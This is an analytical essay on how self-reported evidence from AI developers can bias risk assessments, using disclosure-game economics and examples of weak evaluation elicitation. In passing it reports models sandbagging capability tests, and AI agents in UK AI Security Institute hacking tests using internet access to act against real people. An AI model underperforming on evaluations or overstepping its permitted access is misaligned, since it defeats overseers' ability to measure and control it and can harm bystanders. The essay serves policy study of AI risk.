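# Whether reliance on AI developers' own disclosures inflates or deflates assessed risk

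## Why AI risk assessments rest on what companies disclose

AI risk assessment means judging what harm advanced AI systems could do, how likely that harm is, and how well existing precautions would prevent it. Most of it concerns general-purpose AI, models that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as those behind chatbots and coding assistants. A handful of private companies build the most capable of these models. According to UN India's *AI explained*, an introduction for general readers, the same companies conduct many of the safety assessments. To find out what a new model can do, governments and other outsiders depend heavily on what its developer chooses to publish.

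A developer disclosure is anything a company releases about its own AI, from a table of test scores to a chief executive's remark in an interview. An assessor is a person or body that judges AI risk for others. Assessed risk is the risk an assessor reports, which may differ from the actual risk. Observers disagree about whether company incentives raise or lower assessed risk, because some think developers play dangers down and others think they exaggerate them.

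### Two assessments for governments

Two international bodies now assess AI risk for governments. The older one began at the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 and published the second edition of its report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), in February. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs a writing team of more than 30 people. Over 100 experts contributed, including nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. The team writes for policymakers, covers only risks at the frontier of AI capability, and recommends no policies. It had full discretion over the text, though companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it.

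The other body is the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members from over 2,600 applicants in February 2026, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity. In March they elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. On 1 July they released a first report for governments to discuss in Geneva the following week (United Nations, 2026). The United Nations' *Preliminary Report* covers more topics than Bengio's team did, including the benefits of AI, its effects on children and the languages AI serves badly. It leaves out military uses, which the panel's mandate excludes.

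The UN panel and the Safety Report have people in common. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, and two panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report. Agreement between the two bodies is therefore weaker evidence than two independent confirmations would be.

Both bodies also synthesise existing research, so the quality of their conclusions depends on who produced it. The Safety Report makes this fairly easy to trace by putting an asterisk beside every source that a for-profit AI company published or whose authors mostly work for one. In the section on cyberattacks, the statement that groups linked to nation-states use AI to improve their operations carries four references, all with asterisks. In the section on biological and chemical weapons, the chart comparing AI systems with human experts uses data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google alone.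 The most alarming experiment in that section is Anthropic's own. It found that AI models without the relevant safeguards helped people substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon, whereas earlier trials had found small effects or none. Bengio and colleagues wrote of the chemical and biological tests as a whole that it is "unclear whether these evaluations under- or overestimate risk".

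### What developers know and others do not

According to the United Nations panel, frontier developers, meaning those that build the most capable models, can see inside their systems in a way nobody else can, and they largely design the methods others use to judge those systems' safety. Apart from disclosures required by law, government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Independent assessors apply common standards to medicines and aircraft, and the panel concluded that without something similar, assurance about AI "largely depends on developer goodwill". The panel also noted that leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but that the developers set those thresholds themselves and no outsider verifies them.

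Bengio and colleagues reached much the same view in more detail, in a section on why AI risk is hard to manage. Under "information asymmetries" they listed what developers know and outsiders usually do not: the training data, the safety problems that arose during development, and the results of internal tests. They wrote that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, such as protecting intellectual property and keeping models secure, but that withholding it can also hide bad practice, such as training on unlicensed work. Outsiders cannot easily replicate a leading model, because training one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell, which outsiders cannot examine at all.

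The same section describes market failures that weaken developers' motive to look for and fix problems. Much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither built nor bought the system, so the developer does not bear it. A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. It is also unclear when a developer would be legally liable. Competition alone therefore will not reward a company for discovering and disclosing that its product is dangerous, though this does not prove that any given company hides anything.

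*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on how much they reveal. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but mostly left out the detail others would need to judge those evaluations, including the methods and whether test questions had leaked into the training data. Large developers ranked in the middle. The paper speculates that they want to avoid a conspicuously low rank but have little reason to seek a high one.

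Assessors who set company evidence aside and wait for something better risk acting too late. Both international bodies describe this as part of an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act on thin evidence may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, but if they wait for firm evidence, the damage may already have happened. The bioweapons trials, for example, are slow and expensive, and Bengio and colleagues noted that the earlier ones quickly went out of date because the models kept improving. Developers test a model before they release it, so the earliest evidence about its dangers is usually theirs, and an assessor who discards that evidence to avoid its bias also loses much of the warning time.

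### The objection to the UN panel

A week after the UN panel published its preliminary report, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden accused it of inconsistency. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026), they agreed with the panel that developers' assessments of their own systems are a structural weakness. But they pointed out that the panel's claims about AI capabilities, such as benchmark scores and the estimated growth in the length of tasks AI agents can complete, rely on evidence from developers or organisations close to them, and that the panel never stated how it corrected for this. They argued that a panel's independence depends on whose evidence it admits and how it takes the source into account, as well as on its members and funders. They are not hostile to the project, and one of them,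 Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

The critics' principle is sound, but they could have chosen better examples. The United Nations panel took its benchmark charts from Epoch AI, a research organisation that Bengio and colleagues describe as independent, and its estimate about task length from METR, an evaluator outside the companies. The critics' term "developer-adjacent" covers sources that vary widely in how close they are to developers. A stronger example is the panel's statement that developers "reportedly" use AI to generate 75% of their new code, which it followed by describing a feedback loop that could speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. Only the companies can count their own code. The panel did not say how much it trusted the figure, and a reader cannot tell how much of the argument would still hold if the true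 figure were 40%.

This criticism applies only partly to the Safety Report, which uses asterisks to mark where claims came from. The asterisks don't show how much the writers discounted those claims, if at all, so the question Tucker and colleagues put to one body applies to both.

A separate dispute concerns the panel's funding and its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues noted that the panel named its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions. They also noted that it published no declarations of members' interests, although the UN requires members to disclose them. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, Ahmed (2026) later reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the companies it assesses. These issues matter for trust in the panel,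 but resolving them would not solve the evidence problem, because a panel with no conflicts of interest would still have to rely on the same company documents.

### The kinds of disclosure

Those documents differ a good deal in form. The first four examples in the table below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the last comes from the United Nations panel.

| Kind of disclosure | What it contains | Example |
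|---|---|---|
| Test result | A score or the outcome of a trial | Anthropic's finding that models without safeguards helped people with stand-in tasks for acquiring a bioweapon |
| System card | Tests of a model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards at release | OpenAI's card for GPT-5, which explains why the company treated one version as "High capability" without "definitive evidence" |
| Misuse report | An account of how people abused a model | A developer's report in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of an intrusion |
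| Safety framework | The thresholds at which a company promises extra precautions | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, under which Gemini 2.5 Deep Think set off an early warning for chemical and biological risk |
| Statement by a company or its executives | A claim outside any formal document | The figure of 75% for new code that AI generates |

Disclosures also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Anyone with access to a public model can rerun a benchmark on it, at least roughly. A misuse report rests on account records that only the company holds. A safety framework is a promise, and outsiders learn whether the company will keep it when doing so conflicts with its other interests. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper on model cards (shorter documents similar to system cards), acknowledges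 that developers have reason to present their systems favourably and may disclose selectively. Its proposed remedies include outside audits and independent benchmarks. An assessor who has neither must work from the disclosures and from what they omit, which can also be informative.

### Four parts of risk

An assessor can't correct for bias in companies' disclosures by adjusting everything they publish in one direction, because risk has several parts and a company's interest in exaggerating or understating it differs from one part to the next. Bengio and colleagues separate a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (how it tends to behave). An assessor also needs to know whether the safeguards hold and how much misuse and harm occur.

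For a model that can find and exploit flaws in software, capability is how well it does this when a skilled tester draws out its best performance. Propensity is what it does with that skill when nobody has asked for an attack, such as whether it breaks into another system to finish an assigned task sooner. Safeguards are the measures meant to stop it from causing harm, such as refusal training and misuse filters. The last part is the record of how many attackers have used the model and what damage they did.

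Assessors can learn little about one aspect of a model from evidence about another. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. An assessor who had seen only the scores would have missed the change in behaviour.

The parts of a risk assessment also affect its result in different directions. Greater capability, worse behaviour and more recorded harm raise assessed risk, while stronger safeguards lower it. A company's desire to sell its model can therefore distort the assessment both ways. Customers want a model that is highly capable, behaves well and is hard to abuse. A company that distorts its disclosures to please them will overstate capability, which makes the model look more dangerous. It will also overstate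 safeguards and play down misbehaviour and misuse, which makes the model look less dangerous.

Actual disclosures are mixed in this way. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each announced that a new model might have reached, or might be approaching, a worrying level of ability in biology or chemistry, and that they were taking extra precautions. An assessor who believed such an announcement would have set the risk too high if the warning was exaggerated and too low if the precautions were weaker than claimed, and the same document could lead to both errors. The misuse report about the automated intrusion is also mixed, because it shows that the attacker got past the safeguards but also partly advertises what the model can do.

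### What it means to inflate or deflate

To judge whether disclosure distorts a risk assessment, one can compare the assessment with what the same assessor would conclude after seeing everything the company has. This is a better standard than the real risk, which nobody knows. Let E be all the company's evidence about a model and D the part it discloses. Let A(E) and A(D) be the risk the assessor would report in each case, given the same public evidence. Disclosure inflates assessed risk when A(D) is greater than A(E) and deflates it when A(D) is smaller.

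A company can do either without publishing a single false sentence, and without meaning to. Nor does full access guarantee a correct answer. If R is the real risk, the assessor's total error splits in two:

A(D) − R = [A(D) − A(E)] + [A(E) − R]

The disclosure error, A(D) − A(E), is the amount by which the company's choices about what to release change the assessment. The scientific error, A(E) − R, would remain even if the company released everything. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction between information asymmetries and gaps in scientific understanding, and note that closing the scientific gaps would not remove the asymmetries.

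Suppose a model is good at hacking but scores low on a test of hacking skill. It may have performed below its ability, a behaviour known as sandbagging that experimenters have observed in tests. If this fooled the company's own testers, the error is scientific, and candour would not have prevented it. If a later test revealed the skill and the company left that test out of its disclosures, the error comes from disclosure. The testers may also have made little effort at elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Publishing the low score without mentioning this deflates assessed risk, because an assessor who knew would have trusted the score less. The case is realistic, since outside testers have reportedly used additional software to get more hacking ability out of some models than pre-release testing had found.

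The two errors can also offset each other. If current science leads everyone to underestimate a danger, a company that exaggerates it may accidentally bring the assessment closer to the truth. The company's disclosure has still inflated the assessed risk, and assessors cannot rely on the errors offsetting, because the next exaggeration may be about a danger that scientists already estimate correctly.

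### Three accounts of company incentives

Public debate includes three competing accounts of what developers stand to gain. In the concealment account, companies hide dangers to avoid regulation and delay, which would deflate risk assessments. In the hype account, companies exaggerate what their models can do to win customers and investors, which would inflate assessments. In the capture account, companies stress danger to shape rules in their own favour, which would also inflate assessments. This account is named after regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated companies at the public's expense.

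The hype and capture accounts both predict inflated assessments, so finding one would not show which account was right. Examining the four parts of risk separately distinguishes the accounts better. A company that wants customers has no reason to publicise its model's misbehaviour, but one that wants strict rules for its whole industry might have reason to. The concealment and hype accounts differ on capability, which a company hiding dangers would understate and one chasing sales would overstate. All three accounts agree on safeguards, because a company benefits from making its protections look strong whether it is avoiding regulators, courting buyers or presenting itself as the responsible firm that should help write the rules.

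## What a reader can infer from selective disclosure

Since the early 1980s, economists have studied what people should believe when their informant has a stake in the answer. Their usual examples are salesmen and company managers, and an assessor reading a developer's disclosures is in much the same position as a salesman's customer. How much the listener can infer depends mostly on whether anyone can check the statements and whether the listener knows what evidence exists. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a later paper, divides most of the theory into models where a speaker can say anything and models where a speaker can withhold evidence but cannot lie. AI developers communicate in both ways, since outsiders can check some benchmark scores but not an executive's assurance that a model is safe.

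### Cheap talk and costly signals

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener cannot check. It can still carry information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who hears the sender's message and then takes an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the number falls in. Under further assumptions, the message is more informative when the two sides' preferences are more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist, and the theorem stands.

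A small example shows how this works. Suppose a model's safety s lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The assessor wants an accurate estimate, and the company wants the estimate to be s + b, a little too favourable. The company can call the model "safe" or "unsafe", and it says "unsafe" when s is below some cutoff c. The assessor then estimates c/2 after "unsafe" and (1 + c)/2 after "safe". A company exactly at the cutoff must be indifferent between the two words, so the estimate it would like, c + b, lies halfway between them:

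c + b = (1 + 2c)/4, which gives c = 1/2 − 2b

If the company's bias, b, is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3, so the company calls its model safe 70% of the time. An assessor who knows this estimates the model's safety at 0.65 after "safe" and 0.15 after "unsafe". Those estimates are right on average, so the bias makes them less detailed without pushing assessed risk up or down. If b is 0.01, the company can communicate up to seven grades of safety. Once b reaches 0.25, the cutoff falls to zero and the company says "safe" whatever it knows, so the assessor learns nothing from it. A developer that would suffer badly from a disaster with its own model has some interest in an accurate assessment, so an assessor may learn a little from its assurances, but can't tell how much without knowing b.

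A costly signal is an act or statement that would be too expensive for a speaker who did not mean it. The classic example is higher education. As Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, recounts, the economist Michael Spence treated a degree as a way for talented workers to show employers their ability, since they buy more education than the less talented do. If G is what a speaker gains from being believed, the signal works when

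cost to a sincere speaker < G < cost to an insincere speaker

A developer might offer $100,000 for every working method of getting past its safeguards. The offer costs little if the safeguards are strong and a great deal if they are weak, so making it is some evidence that they are strong. Expense alone isn't evidence of care. Postponing a release by a month is expensive, but if it costs a careless company no more than a careful one, a careless company with enough to gain from looking careful will postpone too.

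### Why silence should count as bad news

When listeners can check statements, the speaker's main tool is selective disclosure, releasing true results that help and withholding the others. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom founded the study of this case. Milgrom noted that his central argument was essentially the same as one in an earlier draft of Grossman's. It follows from this argument that selective disclosure hides nothing under the right conditions.

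In Milgrom's main example, a salesman earns more commission the more a buyer purchases. He has several pieces of data about the product and can conceal any of them or report them as vaguely as he likes. But he can't report anything false, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration or because the law forbids false claims. Milgrom proposed the same model for a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator.

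Smith illustrates the logic with Stanford students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. An employer will assume the others average 2.9, so students between 2.9 and 3.8 benefit from revealing their grades too. Once they do, the remaining students average 2.45, and those above 2.45 now have a reason to reveal theirs. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until an employer can infer that any student who stays silent has the lowest grades.

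Milgrom's proof does not use such a sequence. The salesman can always reveal everything, so he will only choose a report that leaves the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full truth would. But if the buyer understands the salesman's motives, the buyer's estimates cannot be too high on average. Since none is below the truth, none can be above it either. The buyer therefore learns everything that matters for the purchase from any report the salesman chooses. The buyer does this by assuming that anything missing is as bad as it could be.

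The same scepticism applies to vague claims. When a seller says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, Milgrom's buyer infers that it does not exceed the standard by much. An assessor could likewise suppose that a model is only just below a danger threshold when its developer says that it "remains below" the threshold.

This result depends on a strong assumption, which Milgrom acknowledged, that the buyer can verify both the product data and the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know." An assessor can rarely verify both, because a developer can run a test dozens of times with different prompts and software, and outsiders may see only one score.

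Milgrom also examined a buyer who knows how much data there is but can take in only some of it. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports his most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that every unreported result is no better than the worst reported one. Suppose a developer runs ten safety tests scored from 0 to 1, an assessor has time for only three, and the developer reports its best three scores, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. A naive assessor would put the average at 0.8. If all scores were equally likely beforehand, a sceptical assessor would expect the other seven to average 0.35, half the lowest reported score, and would put the overall average at about 0.49. The assessor can make this correction only if they know that there were ten tests.

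Silence can also have an innocent explanation when disclosure is costly. Smith describes a model, developed by Jovanovic and by Verrecchia in the early 1980s, in which publishing a result costs a fixed amount k. A company publishes only if its result exceeds the estimate an assessor would make from its silence by at least k. If results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cutoff is 2k and the estimate after silence is k. With k at 0.1, companies withhold results below 0.2, and a sceptical assessor reads silence as 0.1 instead of the 0 it would infer if publishing were free. Publishing can hurt an AI developer, since details of a dangerous-capability test may help rivals or attackers. Smith considers such costs the more likely explanation for silence when a company plainly has the information, as it would with a leading developer's routine tests before a release. For unusual tests, outsiders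 may not know whether a result exists.

### When the company may have no evidence

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) asks why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One of its explanations is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding bad news from one who has no news, and a manager with no news cannot prove it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops the mathematics and finds that disclosure is then only partial.

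The argument fits safety tests well. Suppose many companies each have a model whose safety, s, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the safest. Each company has run a test, which reveals s with probability q and otherwise gives no result. Let t be the assessor's estimate of s when a company publishes nothing. A company with a result publishes it if s is at least t and withholds it otherwise.

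The silent companies are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all companies has no result, and their models average 1/2. A further share q × t has results between 0 and t, which average t/2. The assessor's estimate after silence should be the average over the whole silent group:

t = [(1 − q) × 1/2 + q × t × t/2] / [(1 − q) + q × t]

Multiplying out gives qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0, and the positive solution is

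t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

*Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity* (Gietzmann and Ostaszewski, 2012) gives Jung and Kwon's equation for any distribution of results. The equation reduces to this formula when results are uniformly distributed.

If q = 0.75, then t = (√0.25 − 0.25)/0.75 = (0.5 − 0.25)/0.75 = 1/3. A quarter of companies have no result and another quarter withhold a result below 1/3, so half of all companies are silent. The other half publish results between 1/3 and 1, which average 2/3, although the true average across all companies is 1/2.

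An assessor who counts only published results will therefore overestimate safety by 1/6 and underestimate risk, even though every published number is true. Counting each unpublished result as 1/3 corrects the overall average, since half of 2/3 plus half of 1/3 is 1/2.

That correction works for the group but not for individual companies. The companies hiding results have models that average 1/6 and the companies with no result have models that average 1/2, but the assessor puts both at 1/3. The sceptical assessor therefore deflates the risk from companies that hide results and inflates it, by the same amount, for companies that have none. An assessor comparing two silent developers can't tell from their silence whether either is hiding a result.

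The outcome changes with the chance that a company has the result:

| Chance that a company has the result (q) | Right estimate after silence (t) | Companies that stay silent | Silent companies that are hiding a result | Average published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.41 | 71% | 29% | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 50% | 50% | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.24 | 32% | 68% | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 10% | 90% | 0.55 |

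Even a 1% chance that a company has no evidence lets many others withhold bad results without being identified. At q = 0.99, a tenth of all companies stay silent, and nine in ten of those are withholding. But an assessor who counts only published results is misled less as testing becomes more common, because fewer bad results stay hidden.

How often a company publishes is a weaker sign of its safety than it may seem. Smith shows that if results follow a normal distribution, a company that everyone expects to do well is no more likely to publish than one that everyone expects to do badly. The assessor expects more of the stronger company, so that company needs a better result before publishing helps it more than staying silent.

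The model assumes that everyone knows q, which is doubtful for AI. Suppose an assessor thinks half of companies have the result when 90% do. The assessor assumes that silent companies average 0.41 for safety, so companies withhold any result below 0.41, and the silent ones actually average 0.27. Across silent and disclosing companies together, the assessor estimates average safety at 0.57 instead of 0.50. An assessor who treats silence as a bad sign can therefore still deflate risk by underestimating how much companies test. Learning whether a test took place should help, even without its result. Dye's *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, which presents a later model, found that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether the firm has received information.

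A company also influences q when it decides what to test. Gietzmann and Ostaszewski model managers who choose how likely they are to discover their firm's value early. They found that managers whose forecasts are least precise disclose most often, which partly compensates for the uncertainty. If something similar holds for AI, a developer that publishes frequently may have models that are unusually hard to predict. However, Gietzmann and Ostaszewski's model concerns share prices, and regulators may not share investors' attitudes to risk. It also leaves out the effect of elicitation on the score itself.

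### A company that wants to look capable

If the company wants to impress customers with its model's capabilities rather than look safe, the algebra stays the same but the effect on assessed risk reverses. Let s now be the result of a capability test, such as how many software flaws a model can exploit, again spread evenly between 0 and 1. With q = 0.75, companies publish results above 1/3. These average 2/3, while the true average is 1/2, so an assessor who counts only published results overestimates capability and therefore risk. Treating silence as a score of 1/3 again removes the error on average.

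A developer may also favor results that make both its capabilities and its safeguards look strong. Suppose risk equals capability multiplied by the weakness of the safeguards, and the two vary independently. The true average risk is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. If developers select each result as above and the assessor counts only what they publish, estimated capability is 2/3, estimated weakness is 1/3, and assessed risk is about 0.22. The errors nearly cancel, leaving a small deflation. This result depends on the formula for risk and on developers being equally selective about both kinds of result. A developer that favored strong capability results but published every failed safeguard would inflate assessed risk considerably.

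### When the assessor does not know what the company wants

On tests of dangerous capabilities, a company would want a low score according to the concealment account but a high score according to the hype account. If the assessor does not know which motive is stronger, an unreported score is much harder to interpret.

Suppose everyone knows that the company has run the test, so that with a known motive silence would reveal the worst. Let p be the probability that the company wants a high score and m the assessor's estimate after silence. A company that wants to look capable withholds scores below m, and one that wants to look harmless withholds scores above m. Averaging over everything the two might be hiding gives

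m = [p × m × m/2 + (1 − p)(1 − m)(1 + m)/2] / [p × m + (1 − p)(1 − m)]

which simplifies to pm² = (1 − p)(1 − m)². When p is 1, m is 0, which is Milgrom's result. When p is 0.8, m is 1/3. A one-in-five chance that the company wants the opposite impression protects a silent company as much as the one-in-four chance of having no evidence did in Dye's case. When p is 0.5, m is 1/2, exactly what the assessor believed beforehand, and silence has no effect on the estimate at all.

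An assessor who thinks the two accounts equally likely therefore has no reason to treat silence as good or bad news, and will be right on average. But among silent companies, models average 1/4 if the company wanted to look capable and 3/4 if it wanted to look harmless.

Being confident in the wrong account of a company's motive is worse. An assessor who is certain that the company wants to look capable will take silence to mean a score of 0. But if the company actually wants to look harmless, it will stay silent whatever it finds, because no published score could make its model look weaker than silence does. The assessor will conclude that the model has no dangerous capability, when on average it scores 1/2.

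Some companies will want a model that is strong enough to sell but not strong enough to provoke a regulator. Smith describes a 1990 disclosure model by Wagenhofer in which good news about a firm makes an outsider more likely to do something that harms it. In some equilibria, the firm discloses only middling values. If this happened with AI, published capability scores would bunch in the middle, and companies would publish no scores for unimpressive models or for the most dangerous ones.

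### Rival interested parties

An assessor need not rely on one source. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) considers a decision-maker whose informants all have a stake in the outcome. Suppose the model above also includes a critic who wants the company's AI to look dangerous, has the same safety result as the company, and is equally free to publish it. The company will publish if the result is safer than the assessor would infer from silence, and the critic will publish if it is more dangerous. The truth comes out even if the assessor is entirely credulous, so opposition between informants can substitute for the assessor's own scepticism.

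This works only if the critic has the evidence. Suppose the company has the result with probability 0.75, as before, and the critic has it independently with the same probability. Nothing is then disclosed in a quarter of cases, down from half without the critic. If the critic's probability is only 0.1, the share falls only to 47%. AI looks closer to the second case, because campaigners and outside researchers rarely see developers' internal results.

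Rival developers know more, but their interests only partly conflict. A company has good reason to show that a competitor's safeguards fail, and it can test them itself if the model is public. It has much less reason to reveal a danger shared by all advanced models, including its own, if doing so would probably lead to stricter rules for the whole industry. Competition should therefore reveal differences between companies more readily than problems they share.

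### Whether readers distrust silence enough

In Dye's model, a properly sceptical assessor marks companies down for silence by just enough that they gain nothing on average from withholding results. Average assessed risk across all companies is therefore the same as if they had published everything. Selective disclosure distorts this average only if assessors are too sceptical or not sceptical enough, and we cannot tell from theory which is more common.

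Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment. Participants played a game in which a sender chose whether to disclose private information to a receiver, who then acted. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so disclosure did not fully unravel. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not sceptical enough about what they had not been told. Senders' stated beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and how much they withheld was strongly related to those beliefs.

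Credulous readers encourage senders to withhold more. In the worked model, if q stays at 0.75 but the assessor reads silence as neutral, worth 1/2, companies withhold every result below 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the silent share rises from 50% to 62.5%. Published results then average 0.75, and the silent companies average 0.35. Because the assessor puts the silent companies at 0.50, they estimate overall safety at 0.59 when the truth is 0.50, which understates risk by about a tenth of the scale.

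Professional risk assessors also sometimes misread silence, though they may be harder to fool than people playing a laboratory game. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of companies' earnings guidance, predicted that investors would misread non-disclosure and that stock returns would therefore be partly predictable. It found that companies' decisions about whether to give guidance do contain information about their later performance. Repeated feedback corrected players' mistakes in the experiment, but people who assess AI risk seldom get such feedback because they seldom find out what a silent company was hiding.

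Readers can also be too sceptical. Smith notes that managers disclose bad news more often than these models can explain, and suggests that managers may want a reputential advantage from candour or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, found that firms disclose less good news when they risk litigation for hiding bad news, so the threat of lawsuits can also change what silence means. AI developers also publish unflattering results, such as those of Anthropic's bioweapons experiment, though a company that wanted strict rules might not regard them as bad news.

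If some developers publish whatever they find, an assessor should judge silence less harshly. Suppose half of all developers are candid and the other half publish only what helps them, with q still at 0.75. The right estimate for a silent developer rises from 0.33 to 0.39, because a candid developer is silent only when it has no result. An assessor who treated every developer as strategic would rate the silent ones too low and slightly inflate the risk.

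## How companies can make risks look smaller

A bad test result can hurt the developer that finds it by delaying a release, giving regulators a reason to step in, supplying evidence for a later lawsuit or putting customers off. It can also oblige the company to add safeguards that make the product worse to use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Fable 5.1 says that filters against misuse will keep blocking some harmless requests along with the dangerous ones.

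When a company tests its own model, the testers work for an organisation that would prefer the model to pass. This can skew the findings even if nobody lies, because staff may recheck an alarming score but accept a reassuring one. Suppose a test wrongly clears a dangerous model one time in five. If the company reruns the test whenever the model fails, a second run raises the chance of a wrong clearance from 20% to 36%, and a third to 49%.

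Companies also have reasons to be candid. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that developers want to reassure policymakers and may want a reputation as "best in class". A danger that comes to light after an accident will also usually cost more than one the company admitted. If admitting a finding costs C, exposure after hiding it costs L, and the chance of exposure is r, hiding pays when

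r × L < C

If disclosing evidence of a risk would cost a company $50 million and being caught hiding it would cost $400 million, hiding it is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below one in eight. The chance may well be lower than that for evidence that never leaves the company.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", because this has gone badly in other industries. It notes that public information rarely reveals whether a developer "softened or withheld" negative findings. The documented cases show how a finding can get lost, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens, because they exclude cases that left no trace.

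A finding must get through six steps to reach an assessor. Someone must run the test, get the model to perform at its best, judge the score against a sensible pass mark and publish the result in time. The company must also report on models that only its own staff use, and those staff must feel free to raise problems. If bad findings get through each step 90% of the time and good findings 98% of the time, 53% of bad findings and 89% of good ones will reach the assessor. If half of all findings were bad, only 37% of those the assessor saw would be, even though no single step had gone badly wrong.

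### Missing and weak tests

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, paused its highest-risk hacking tests after AI agents used their internet access during one of them to act against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute tightened its controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing around the start of October. The institute stopped because the tests were unsafe, not because it was rushing or had something to hide, and it announced the pause, so assessors knew which results were missing. If a company skipped a test for the same reason and did not disclose it, assessors could not tell whether it had acted out of caution or convenience.

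Weak elicitation is better documented. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (AI Lab Watch, June 2025) reviewed the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It also discussed Meta, whose model's score on one set of hacking tests rose from 5% to 100% when other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model was not dangerous, but Meta was wrong to argue that its tests had ruled out danger.

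Anthropic's results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, raise a similar problem. The company scored its Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and the older Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR, an outside evaluator, had already scored the older model at 0.51. The gap between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models, though Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable.

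Allowing a model fewer attempts at a task can also make it look less capable. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts allowed and got about 0.72. Anthropic had once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that someone could probably improve a model with a 10% success rate quite easily. If the tries are independent, such a model has a 65% chance of passing (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10% on a single try. Anthropic later gave its models one attempt on these tasks, as OpenAI did.

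Allowing several attempts is the better measure when a user can check the outputs and keep the best, as with most programming. A single attempt may be more realistic for a task where one mistake ruins the whole effort. The choice is therefore partly technical, and none of these cases proves intent. DeepMind published the higher figure itself, and Meta's result looks like haste or inexperience. Stein-Perlman also described his examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic study.

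Poor elicitation predictably lowers a capability score, whether it is careless or deliberate. Some developers now report more about their elicitation. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on elicitation and one on deliberate underperformance by the model.

### Pass marks that outsiders cannot see

A test score is hard to interpret until someone decides what score would be worrying. Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that companies published strong results and declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four biology tests for its model o3, which did well on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but it did not explain why these results fell short of danger.

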